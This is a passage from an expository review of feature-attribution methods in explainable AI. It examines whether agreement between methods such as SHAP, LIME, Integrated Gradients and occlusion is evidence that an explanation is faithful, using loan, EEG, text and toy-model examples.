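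Gradient times input fails the first check on the bent loan formula, which counts income only up to 50. Two applicants who earn 49.5 and 50.5 but are otherwise identical to the original applicant score 16.75 and 17, so their cases are very close. Gradient times input gives income 24.75 points for the first and zero for the second, while occlusion with a baseline of zero gives it 24.75 and 25. If the lender drops gradient times input before comparing methods, the remaining three (occlusion, Integrated Gradients and SHAP) agree about income.

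A program that printed the formula's four coefficients for every applicant would pass the first check perfectly and fail the second. It corresponds to the method in the probability argument that flags a feature whether or not the feature matters. The second check removes methods whose agreement would provide no information.

Taken strictly, though, the second check is too demanding. Two applicants who earn 60 and 90 and are otherwise identical get the same score, because the formula ignores income above 50. Occlusion gives both the same explanation, and rightly so. If the distance between cases depends on their inputs, occlusion fails. Schuster and Boge therefore offer a weaker condition, which allows some exceptions:

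Pr[ d(A(z), A(w)) < Δ | d′(z, w) > ε₂ ] < λ

The probability that two very different cases get nearly the same explanation must stay below a limit λ. They relax the second condition of explanatory robustness in the same way.

On this view, every method must pass its own checks before anyone compares it with others, since several unsound methods could agree by chance. This order also has a mathematical advantage. Suppose A's explanations for two different cases are more than δ₂ apart, and A and B agree on each case to within ε₃. By the triangle inequality, A's explanation for one case and B's for the other must be more than δ₂ − ε₃ apart. When ε₃ is much smaller than δ₂, A's explanation is therefore much closer to B's for the same case than to B's for the other, so their agreement depends on which case is being explained.

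The methods must also have the same goal. Schuster and Boge say it would make no sense to compare a global SHAP explanation of a whole model with a local LIME explanation of one prediction. A mismatch between them would not be evidence against either.

Several popular methods fail these conditions. Schuster and Boge cite experiments in which adding a constant to the input data changed several kinds of heatmap but not the network's prediction, and a case in which very similar heatmaps explained two radically different predictions. Other researchers found that many heatmaps look much the same for trained and untrained networks. Methods with such faults could agree closely.

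Passing is harder to interpret. Reversing the sign of every occlusion score would make debt appear to help the applicant and income appear to hurt. The distances between explanations would stay the same, so the reversed method would pass both of its own checks whenever occlusion does. Two programs with this sign error would agree with each other and pass all four conditions.

Schuster and Boge concede that consistency does not ensure correctness. They present their criteria as necessary for trust because users cannot tell which of two conflicting explanations is right. Their study is conceptual, and the experiments they cite show only that failing the checks is a bad sign. They leave it to future work to measure how often explanations that pass are correct, using benchmarks with known answers. Until someone does, the criteria can be used to rule methods out but not to estimate the probabilities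 in the probability argument.

### Agreement in recent practice

In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) built a tool that displays TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME explanations side by side. They tried it on a well-known dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, each labelled a good or bad credit risk. Their random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, classified about 76% of 300 test applicants correctly.

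For each feature, the tool groups applicants by value and colours each group by its average attribution. It also extracts if-then rules from the trees and draws a square for each range of values, with larger squares for ranges that more rules use. Users judge agreement by eye, as the tool does not measure it.

The methods agreed most clearly on savings of less than 100 Deutschmarks. All three scored this feature as pushing towards a bad risk when it was true of an applicant and away from a bad risk when it was false, and many rules used it. All three also scored long loans and large amounts as pushing towards a bad risk. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues read such agreement as stronger evidence that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique. They add that it does not show that the model is correct or fair, or that the features cause people to default.

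On this modest view, the strength of the evidence depends on which methods agree. TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP are both designed to compute Shapley values, so agreement between them rules out mainly estimation errors. Agreement between either of them and LIME rules out more. For age, TreeSHAP and LIME both gave positive scores to the youngest applicants and negative scores to several older groups, while Kernel SHAP agreed about the youngest but was close to zero elsewhere. If both SHAP programs were exact and used the same value function, they would return identical scores. The difference between their scores must therefore come from estimation or settings, and is little evidence of how the forest uses age.

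All three attribution methods agreed on the feature recording whether applicants had other instalment plans, but the rules indicated the opposite, and Kathirgamanathan and colleagues advise caution about that feature. In a second case study, on 2,148 weather events, the three attribution methods showed the same patterns at different strengths but matched the rules less clearly. The researchers explain that a split deep in a tree adds to the rule count just as an early split does, even though few cases reach it. A feature can therefore appear in many rules and have little effect on the predictions, so the conflict over instalment plans may be less serious than it looks.

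Three specialists tried the tool on the weather data. All of them thought it would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction, and the other two were unsure.

In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) applied six attribution methods to each of several large models that classify recordings of brain activity from scalp electrodes. They computed the Spearman correlation between the electrode rankings from every pair of methods and used the average as a supplementary robustness score. They say a high score means that the conclusions do not depend on the choice of method.

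One of their datasets has recordings from 19 electrode channels for 64 people, some healthy and some with depression. For the CBraMod model and the healthy group, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and GradientSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients, all ranked the same five channels highest. There are 11,628 ways to choose five channels out of 19, so the four methods are very unlikely to have agreed by chance. Occlusion's top five included four of the same channels.

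The sixth method, Grad-CAM, had a consistency score of −0.36, against about 0.70 for each of the others. Ma and Wang point out that it was designed for a different kind of network. If each score is a method's average correlation with the other five, the average correlation between methods is 0.53 with Grad-CAM and about 0.97 without it. One unsuitable method can therefore hide almost perfect agreement among the rest, which is a practical reason to screen methods first, as Schuster and Boge recommend.

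Ma and Wang also checked the methods by masking channels one at a time and measuring how much the model's output fell. As the view predicts, the five methods that agreed for CBraMod and the healthy group had correlations of 0.95 or more with these effects, while Grad-CAM had a correlation of −0.34.

In another experiment, Ma and Wang divided recordings into five time segments. Four methods each had a correlation of exactly 0.8 with the measured effects, and Ma and Wang call this consistency moderate evidence that the attributions are reliable. But methods can have equal scores without agreeing with each other. Two rankings of five segments can each have a correlation of 0.8 with a third ranking and only 0.3 with each other.

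A model called BIOT did not fit the pattern. On recordings that doctors had classed as abnormal, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP had consistency scores between 0.59 and 0.68, but their correlations with the measured effects ranged from −0.02 to 0.27. Occlusion had a consistency score of 0.33 but a correlation of 0.76 with the effects. Occlusion had an advantage on this test because it also masks parts of the input and measures the drop. Still, anyone judging by agreement alone would have preferred the other four methods. Ma and Wang recommend using masking tests to choose between methods that disagree, and their BIOT results are a reason to run the same tests when methods agree.

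## The view that agreement does not test an explanation

Ma and Wang used agreement between methods to supplement masking tests. Other researchers, studying language models, used it to decide whether a method was valid. A group at the University of Amsterdam argues against this second use, because two explanations can match or differ whether or not either is faithful.

### How agreement became a test

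Many language models have a step called attention, which gives each word in a text a weight. The model combines its internal representations of the words in proportion to these weights. The weights look like a ready-made explanation, and researchers often displayed them as heatmaps over the text.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output after deleting the word (leave-one-out). They ranked the words by each measure and found that attention was often uncorrelated with the gradient. They also found very different sets of attention weights that led to equivalent predictions, and concluded that people should not treat the weights as explanations.

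The low correlations count against attention only if a valid explanation has to correlate with the gradient and leave-one-out measures. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, called this premise "consistency". The premise had some support, since those two measures correlated well with each other. But Jain and Wallace had conceded in *Attention is not Explanation* that neither measure is sufficient for interpreting a model. They had also computed the gradient with the attention weights held fixed, which left out any effect a word has by changing the weights.

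Later researchers used the comparison to evaluate explanations. Mohankumar and colleagues, for example, trained a network so that its attention weights correlated better with Integrated Gradients, and presented this as evidence that the weights were more faithful. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) named the practice "agreement as evaluation" and tested it.

### The Amsterdam experiments

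Neely and colleagues compared attention with five newer methods: LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, and DeepSHAP. The last two estimate Shapley values; GradientSHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT.

They explained predictions from two models. One was the BiLSTM that Jain and Wallace had used, which reads a text word by word in both directions. The other was DistilBERT, a small transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. For two of the five datasets, the models had to decide whether a film review was positive. For the other three, they had to decide whether one sentence followed from another or whether two questions were duplicates. The researchers explained 500 randomly chosen predictions from each dataset and averaged the Kendall correlations between the methods' rankings of the words.

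| Average Kendall correlation | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| The five methods with each other | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with the five methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients with GradientSHAP | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| GradientSHAP with DeepSHAP | 0.47 | 0.09 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.11 means that two methods put a pair of words in the same order about 55% of the time, and a correlation of 0.43 means they do so 71% of the time. Random rankings would agree 50% of the time. The first row excludes the comparisons of Integrated Gradients with GradientSHAP and of DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, because the algorithms in each pair are similar and would inflate the average.

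Jain and Wallace judge attention by how well it agrees with other explanation methods. By that standard, attention does slightly better on DistilBERT than the methods used to judge it. Its correlation with them is 0.17, while their correlation with each other is 0.11. If a valid method had to agree with the rest, at most one of the five methods could be close to the truth about DistilBERT, and nobody could tell which. Neely and colleagues think it is more reasonable to drop the requirement that valid methods agree.

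Low correlations alone do not justify dropping the requirement that methods agree. If every prediction had one correct ranking of the words, the low correlations for DistilBERT would mean that most methods were far from it. The case against the requirement therefore also depends on whether a prediction can have several correct rankings.

### More than one correct ranking

Two correct explanations of the straight loan formula can disagree. Income has the largest score by magnitude when the baseline is zero, but only the third largest when the baseline is the average applicant. The Kendall correlation between the two lists of scores is only 0.33. Checking both lists against the formula shows that neither contains a mistake, but a researcher who saw them without the formula might conclude that at least one method was faulty.

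In other cases, the words have no clear order of importance even with a fixed baseline. Neely and colleagues ask which of two words matters more when together they indicate a contradiction. Suppose a model compares "The man is asleep" with "The man is awake". Deleting either "asleep" or "awake" removes the contradiction, so there is no good reason to rank one above the other. Two methods could each give the two words nearly equal scores and still rank them differently.

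A ranking is a very short summary of what a model does, and Neely and colleagues argue that many such summaries may be equally faithful. If so, comparing methods for agreement cannot identify the correct one. Two methods may disagree because they summarise different aspects of the model, or agree because they leave out the same aspect.

A ranking can still be wrong under this argument. A list that put time in job first for the loan applicant would be wrong with either baseline. Neely and colleagues did not measure how many of their rankings were faithful to DistilBERT, so some of the disagreement they found may come from errors.

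Neely, Schouten and colleagues accept rank correlation as a test when researchers know the true ranking, and otherwise recommend diagnostic tests of each method. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), a longer version of their study, also suggests asking people whether the explanations fit their intuition about the task. This proposal is weaker because an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

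### What people do when methods conflict

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, who usually looked at the five to ten highest-ranked features. Sixteen of them also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

Krishna and colleagues then measured how often explanations conflict. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. They used enough samples that adding more would hardly have changed the scores, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the conflicts.

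For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. For a model that sorts news by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. This measure is strict, since random rankings of a typical 44-word text would match in about 2% of positions.

For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the features may affect agreement, although the two comparisons also involve different methods.

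To find out how people choose between conflicting explanations, they showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations from the defendant model, picked because they disagreed strongly. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. In 38% of cases they chose neither and said it depended.

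The participants' reasons often had little to do with the prediction. A third concerned a method's theory or how recently its paper was published. In 23% of the reasons, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, and in another 32% they said that one explanation fitted their intuition better.

Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, five described no way of resolving the conflict, and only two proposed measuring how well each explanation fitted the model. The study is small, but it suggests that disagreement rarely works as a warning in practice, because most people do not know what to check next.

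### Different settings, different quantities

Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and that gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. But the two pairs consistently disagreed with each other, even on logistic regression, a model simple enough for people to read its coefficients.

The loan formula suggests why. Its gradient is its coefficients, which rank credit history first, but gradient times input ranks income first. The gradient measures how a small change in a feature would affect the output, while gradient times input measures how much the feature's current value adds to the output compared with a value of zero. Both are correct, and they would conflict on any linear model whose features have values of very different sizes.

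Sarpong and Commey generalise this point. To them, an attribution method is a set of choices about the value function, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, and the way of altering inputs. A disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share these choices. They say it would be strange if the plain gradient and Kernel SHAP agreed, since they compute different quantities. They propose four steps for anyone who finds a disagreement:

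1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. One may explain a probability and the other the score behind it, or one may score pixels and the other regions.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps have not accounted for it.

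The second step omits the path and the way of altering inputs, but the principle covers both, so a careful user would compare them too.

Such choices matter even within a single method. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that finds floods in radar images. They used a form of occlusion, varying the size and shape of the covered patches and what filled them, such as the image's lowest value, pixels from elsewhere or the patch's own pixels in shuffled order. Some settings produced contradictory heatmaps for the same image and model.

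The filling matters especially in radar images because its values can have a physical meaning. Calm water looks dark to radar, for example, so filling a patch with the lowest value could make it look flooded. A user who ran only one version would not see this disagreement.

Disagreement can still expose a fault when two methods are supposed to compute the same thing. Neely and colleagues describe GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP as two versions of SHAP, yet on DistilBERT their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.09. They conclude that the two are not interchangeable, but that neither is necessarily wrong. But if both programs use the same value function and baseline, at least one must be estimating the Shapley values badly. Sarpong and Commey's third step would help identify which.

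Their principle also does not settle what agreement shows when methods do not share these choices. Integrated Gradients and occlusion alter the input in different ways but agree on the linear loan formula, because no feature's effect depends on the others or levels off. Their agreement reflects a fact about the formula, which is the kind of evidence Levins looked for in models with different simplifications. But both methods used a baseline of zero, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears if the applicant wanted a comparison with the average applicant.

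### Rank or linear correlation

Defenders of agreement reply that the methods agree more than Kendall correlations suggest. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." They imagine two methods that give the seven words these scores:

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
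| Method A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Method B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Both methods attribute the prediction almost entirely to "great". But they rank the other six words in opposite orders, so they disagree on the order of 15 of the 21 pairs of words, and the Kendall correlation is −0.43. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, is 0.99. Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson correlation because small differences among unimportant words hardly affect it.

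This is a fair criticism of the Amsterdam experiments, and Neely and colleagues provide an example. For one film review, almost all of their methods highlighted the word "technically" and the heatmaps looked broadly alike, but the average Kendall correlation was 0.01. They treat this as a reason to distrust rank correlation. The example also weakens their claim that the methods disagree, which they based on rank correlations.

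The size of the correction is modest, however. Jukić and colleagues repeated the comparison on DistilBERT with four methods and four datasets. The average Kendall correlations were between 0.15 and 0.18, and the average Pearson correlations were between 0.28 and 0.36. Part of this rise comes from the different scales of the two measures. For scores with a bell-shaped joint distribution, a Kendall correlation τ corresponds to a Pearson correlation of

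r = sin(πτ/2)

so 0.15 to 0.18 on one scale is about 0.23 to 0.28 on the other, with no change in how well the methods agree. Real attribution scores need not follow such a distribution, so the conversion is only a rough guide.

Their averages also include the comparisons of Integrated Gradients with GradientSHAP and of DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP. If these are left out, as they are from the Amsterdam averages, the Pearson correlations fall to between 0.20 and 0.27. Neely and colleagues also computed Pearson and Spearman correlations on their own data and reported similar results. Krishna and colleagues tried several measures that are more lenient and found only slightly less disagreement.

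A lenient measure can also hide differences that matter. If someone needed the two most important words in the Rashomon sentence, method A would return "great" and "is", and method B would return "great" and "The".

Other measures give high agreement scores even more easily. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compared attention weights with gradient-based importance scores for 10,000 images. For most images the Kendall correlation was about 0.05, but the cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of scores, was above 0.7. The paper interprets this as only weak consistency, which seems right because cosine similarity can be high even for opposite rankings when no score is negative. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.67 and a Kendall correlation of −1.

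Jukić and colleagues also found a way to raise agreement. During training, they penalised the network when its internal representation of a word drifted far from the word's original representation. On DistilBERT, the average Pearson correlations rose to between 0.51 and 0.60, while the model's performance changed by two points or less. They chose this technique because earlier work had found that it made attention more faithful. But the methods were now explaining a different network, so the result does not help us choose between conflicting explanations of the original one.

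They justify using agreement by arguing that a trained model can have only one ranking of feature importance for each decision, so whenever two methods differ, at least one must be unfaithful. The loan formula is a counterexample, since its two baselines give different correct rankings for the same decision. The claim is plausible only once the baseline and the other choices that Sarpong and Commey list are fixed.

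One of their own results also casts doubt on using agreement to grade explanations. On all four datasets, the methods agreed less about texts that the model learned to classify easily than about texts on which its predictions wavered. For short film reviews, the average Pearson correlation was 0.24 for the easy texts and 0.36 for the others. Jukić and colleagues suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for the right answer that small changes barely affect the prediction, which makes it harder for gradient-based methods to find what matters. Grading by agreement would give explanations of easy predictions lower marks, and without the true importances nobody could tell whether those marks were correct. They acknowledge that judging methods by agreement assumes most of them are close to the truth, and that they cannot verify this. They still think agreement adds credibility alongside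 other tests.

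## How much SHAP's axioms leave open

SHAP's axioms determine how to divide a value function, but they do not restrict which value function to use. Two people who choose different value functions can therefore satisfy every axiom and still report different scores for the same prediction of the same model.

### A copied feature

Suppose a model's output is f = a, and the data also contain a feature b that the model ignores. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and b always equals a. We want to explain the output at a = 1, b = 1. The output there is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the scores must add up to the difference, 0.5.

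When we know b but not a, we can calculate the expected output in two ways. We can draw a at random from the data without looking at b, which gives 0.5. Researchers call this an interventional value function, because it amounts to setting a by hand. Or we can use a conditional value function, which takes into account that b = 1 only occurs with a = 1, so the expected output is 1.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
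|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with only a known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only b known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP score of a | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| SHAP score of b | 0 | 0.25 |

Both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms. In the interventional column, b adds nothing to any set, so the dummy axiom requires it to score zero. In the conditional column, b adds exactly what a adds, so symmetry requires the two features to score the same. The axioms apply to the numbers in the table, which differ between the columns even though the model is the same.

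Which scores are more useful depends on what someone wants to know. A programmer checking which inputs the model uses needs the 0.5 and the 0, while an auditor looking for discrimination may prefer the equal split. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino recalled that women appeared to get lower credit limits on the Apple Card in 2019 than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. If another input stood in for gender, an interventional score for gender would still be zero, but a conditional score could reveal the link.

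### Impossible inputs or credit for unused features

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two value functions a "catch-22" because each has a serious fault.

Interventional scores depend on how the model treats inputs that never occur. Suppose a second model matches f = a everywhere except at a = 1, b = 0, where it outputs 3. Since b always copies a, the two models give the same output for every real case. But at a = 1, b = 1, the interventional score for a changes from 0.5 to 1, and the score for b changes from 0 to −0.5. The second model does use b, so these scores are not exactly wrong, but they describe behaviour that never affects a real prediction. The conditional scores are 0.25 for each input in both models.

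Impossible inputs arise easily. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a dataset's third feature is the product of the first two. Drawing the third independently almost always gives a value that isn't their product, and the model has learned little about such inputs. People can also exploit this. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations didn't reveal the discrimination.

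The conditional value function avoids impossible inputs, but it requires estimating how every set of features predicts the rest, and d features have 2ᵈ sets. The scores also depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a model outputs 1 when A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise, where A and B are independent and each is 1 half the time. At A = B = 1, each gets a score of 0.375. If the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B, to the list, formulas that Kumar and colleagues derived for this situation give A a score of 0.417, and B and C 0.167 each.

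With C added, A is far ahead of B instead of level with it, and B and C together score less than B did alone. This happens because A adds 0.25 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes later, and it comes first in half of the orders with two features but only a third of them with three. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B were a sensitive characteristic and C a perfect substitute for it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different figures.

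Frye and colleagues' proposed solution gives up symmetry and counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If b is a copy of a, then a always comes first and gets the whole 0.5. But if a is the copy, b gets the whole 0.5, although the model never uses it. The scores now depend on causal knowledge that nobody can get from the model, which Kumar and colleagues regard as a significant limitation.

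Another response is to add axioms. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when two features carry the same information, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, removing one should leave the other's score unchanged. Conditional SHAP fails this in the copied-feature example, since a scores 0.25 with b on the list and 0.5 without it. No rule that keeps efficiency could meet the requirement there, because a and b would each need 0.5 but their scores must add up to 0.5.

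Anyone who runs SHAP software chooses between the conditional and interventional value functions, perhaps without knowing it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but Kernel SHAP draws the missing features without regard to the known ones, so its scores are interventional. Kumar and colleagues class the standard TreeSHAP as conditional because it fills in missing features using the training examples that reached each leaf. Even so, a tree for f = a never splits on b and holds no information about the link between them, so TreeSHAP would give b zero. Two SHAP programs can therefore give different scores for the same forest even when both calculate correctly. This may partly explain why TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP gave different results for the age of German loan applicants.

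### How much correlation matters

Exact copies are rare, but features in lending data are often related, as a loan's size is to its monthly repayment. Cickovic and Serafino tested the effect of weaker correlation. They generated data with 50,000 rows and 50 features and made the outcome a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two global methods. They compared each ranking with the ranking by true weight and repeated the procedure 500 times.

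When the features were independent, the Spearman correlations were close to 1. When the features were correlated, with a median absolute correlation of only about 0.2, the median agreement with the true ranking typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. In many runs, top-three features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

These figures probably overstate how unfaithful the methods were, because the true weights describe the data, not what the models learned. If a random forest relied on a correlated substitute, Cickovic and Serafino would have counted a faithful ranking as an error. This distinction matters a great deal to a refused applicant, but hardly at all to someone who wants to know what drives loan defaults.

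Cickovic and Serafino consider the conditional and causal versions of SHAP largely impractical for routine work. The conditional version needs an estimate of how all the features vary together, and the causal version needs a diagram of what causes what, which most projects lack. They suggest grouping related features and reporting one score per group. This works in the copied-feature example because a and b, treated as a single feature, score 0.5 under either value function. However, the explanation no longer shows which feature in the group the model uses.

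### Different rules with the same scores

Even when the features are independent and everyone agrees on the baseline, SHAP scores can leave out information an applicant needs. Suppose one lender approves people who have both a guarantor and collateral, and a second approves people who have either. If a stands for the guarantor and b for the collateral, the first rule is a AND b (ab), and the second is a OR b (a + b − ab). The baseline is someone with neither, and both lenders approve an applicant who has both.

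| Method | Scores for AND | Scores for OR |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Linear fit to all four inputs, equally weighted | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The feature added second gets the whole point under AND, and the feature added first gets it under OR, so SHAP's average over the two orders is 0.5 for each feature under both rules. For Integrated Gradients, the gradient for a rises from 0 to 1 along the path under AND and falls from 1 to 0 under OR, so it averages 0.5 under both. The linear fit, a simple relative of LIME, measures the average difference each feature makes across the four inputs, which is also 0.5 under either rule.

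If the guarantor withdraws, the first lender refuses the applicant and the second still approves. Nobody could predict which would happen from the first three rows of the table, even though those methods agree perfectly. Occlusion and gradient times input do distinguish the two rules, but anyone who ran all five methods and went with the majority would discard those two results.

The efficiency axiom is part of the reason SHAP doesn't distinguish a feature that the approval depends on from one that has a substitute. It requires the scores to add up to 1 for both AND and OR, because the output is 1 in both cases. Occlusion keeps the distinction but violates the axiom, since its scores add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR.

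A third lender might approve only people who have exactly one of the two features, and so refuse our applicant, who has both. SHAP and Integrated Gradients would then give both features a score of zero, although losing either one would get the applicant approved. A low score therefore does not show that a feature has no effect.

Kumar and colleagues describe a model that multiplies several independent continuous features, each averaging zero. SHAP gives every feature an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If three features have the values 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each feature scores about 6.7, even though raising the first by one would add 20 to the output and raising the third by one would add only 2.

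They connect such results to the linearity axiom. The game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein had already called it "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and the dummy axiom, because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. This criticism has limited force against SHAP, since Young's theorem derives the same values from consistency without assuming linearity. Someone who dislikes the equal shares has to object to consistency, symmetry or efficiency instead.

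### A theorem about small changes

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that a similar loss of information affects a wide range of models and methods. Their theorem covers every method with two properties. The first, completeness, is a form of efficiency in which the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. The second is a mild form of linearity. If the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and the interventional form of SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but left it to future work.

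The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how a model's output would change if one feature moved a limited distance from its current value while the others stayed the same. For example, an applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. A test uses the attribution scores to choose between two possible answers. Two numbers measure how good the test is. The first is its lowest chance of being right among all models for which the first answer is true, and the second is its lowest chance among all models for which the second answer is true. Tossing a coin gives one half for each, a total of 1. The theorem is that no test based on the attribution scores can achieve a total above 1.

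The theorem has two conditions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and some of the baseline lies outside the range in question. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either way within the range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not. The AND and OR rules illustrate the same problem, though the theorem does not cover them because their features take only two values.

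The proof builds two models that behave differently in the region we care about but get the same score. One feature is enough to show this. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline x = 0, and suppose we want to know how the model behaves between 0.5 and 1.5.

- The first model is f = x, which rises throughout.
- The second climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, and then falls along the line 2 − x until x = 1.5.

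Both models output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so completeness forces both to have a score of 1. But raising x from 1 to 1.2 increases the first model's output to 1.2 and lowers the second's to 0.8. Anyone who sees only the score must give the same answer for both models and will be wrong about one. For models with many features, Bilodeau and colleagues add up one such function per feature and adjust the slopes outside the range until the scores match.

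They state the theorem for one method at a time, but their construction also applies to several methods together. Every complete and linear method with the same baseline gives the models they build the same score, so a test that uses both SHAP and Integrated Gradients does no better than a test that uses only one. The two methods agree perfectly on both models, and their agreement doesn't indicate whether the output is rising or falling. A second baseline at x = 3 would not help in the one-feature example either, because we could extend the falling model so that its output matches the other model's there.

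Adding a method that the theorem doesn't cover can help. The plain gradient is one such method because it is not complete, and at x = 1 it is 1 for the rising model and −1 for the falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient always correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. But if someone runs SHAP alongside the gradient, the gradient alone answers that question, and agreement with SHAP adds no further evidence.

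The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that SHAP misleads people half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved an average-case result for a family of simple one-feature models with a randomly drawn coefficient. In this family, the sign of the score is the opposite of the model's slope at the input at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, moved individual features by up to a tenth of their range, and recorded the change in the output. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether an increase would raise the output and at finding the features to which the output was most sensitive. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

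A defender of SHAP can say that it was never meant to predict the effect of small changes, because it compares the input with a baseline that may be far away. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model with one feature has the formula 2 − (x − 1)², and its average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2, so the feature scores +2. That score correctly explains why this person's output is above average, but it would be a mistake to conclude that raising x would increase the output further.

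People do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' measured survival. That may be true of those criteria, but the Shapley values alone could not establish it.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model for it directly. To find out whether a feature matters nearby, one can change it many times, run the model each time and check whether the output moves. They proved that this works if there is a limit to how fast the output can change. As an example, they take ten pixels where a watermark might appear and test whether changing them by 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 runs of the model, the test would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and would never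 report one that did not exist. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so the approach suits narrow questions. In the example of the two lenders, one run without the guarantor is enough to answer the question.

### Features that cannot affect the prediction

Some critics go further and argue that SHAP scores are misleading even when exact. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge the scores against a logical definition of relevance. They look for sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are, and keep only the sets that would lose this guarantee if any feature were dropped. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets. For the applicant with a guarantor and collateral, the AND rule has one such set, containing both features,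 and the OR rule has two, containing one feature each. Both features are relevant under either rule, but we can distinguish the rules by their sets and not by their SHAP scores.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, a 2024 article by Marques-Silva and Huang, applies the definition to an imaginary college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. Every honours student gets a prediction of 1. Among the other students, those studying arts get 7 if they come from a city and 4 if they do not, and the rest get 0. For an honours student from a city who studies science, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1, so it is the only relevant feature.

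If every combination of features is equally likely, the exact SHAP scores are 0 for honours status, 0.08 for coming from a city and −0.5 for studying science. Honours status scores 0 even though it alone decides the prediction, because its effects cancel. The average prediction is 1.42, and learning first that the student is in the honours programme lowers it to 1. But if we already know that the student studies science, the average is 0.5, and learning honours status raises it to 1. Over all the orders in which the features can be learned, these increases and decreases add up to exactly zero.

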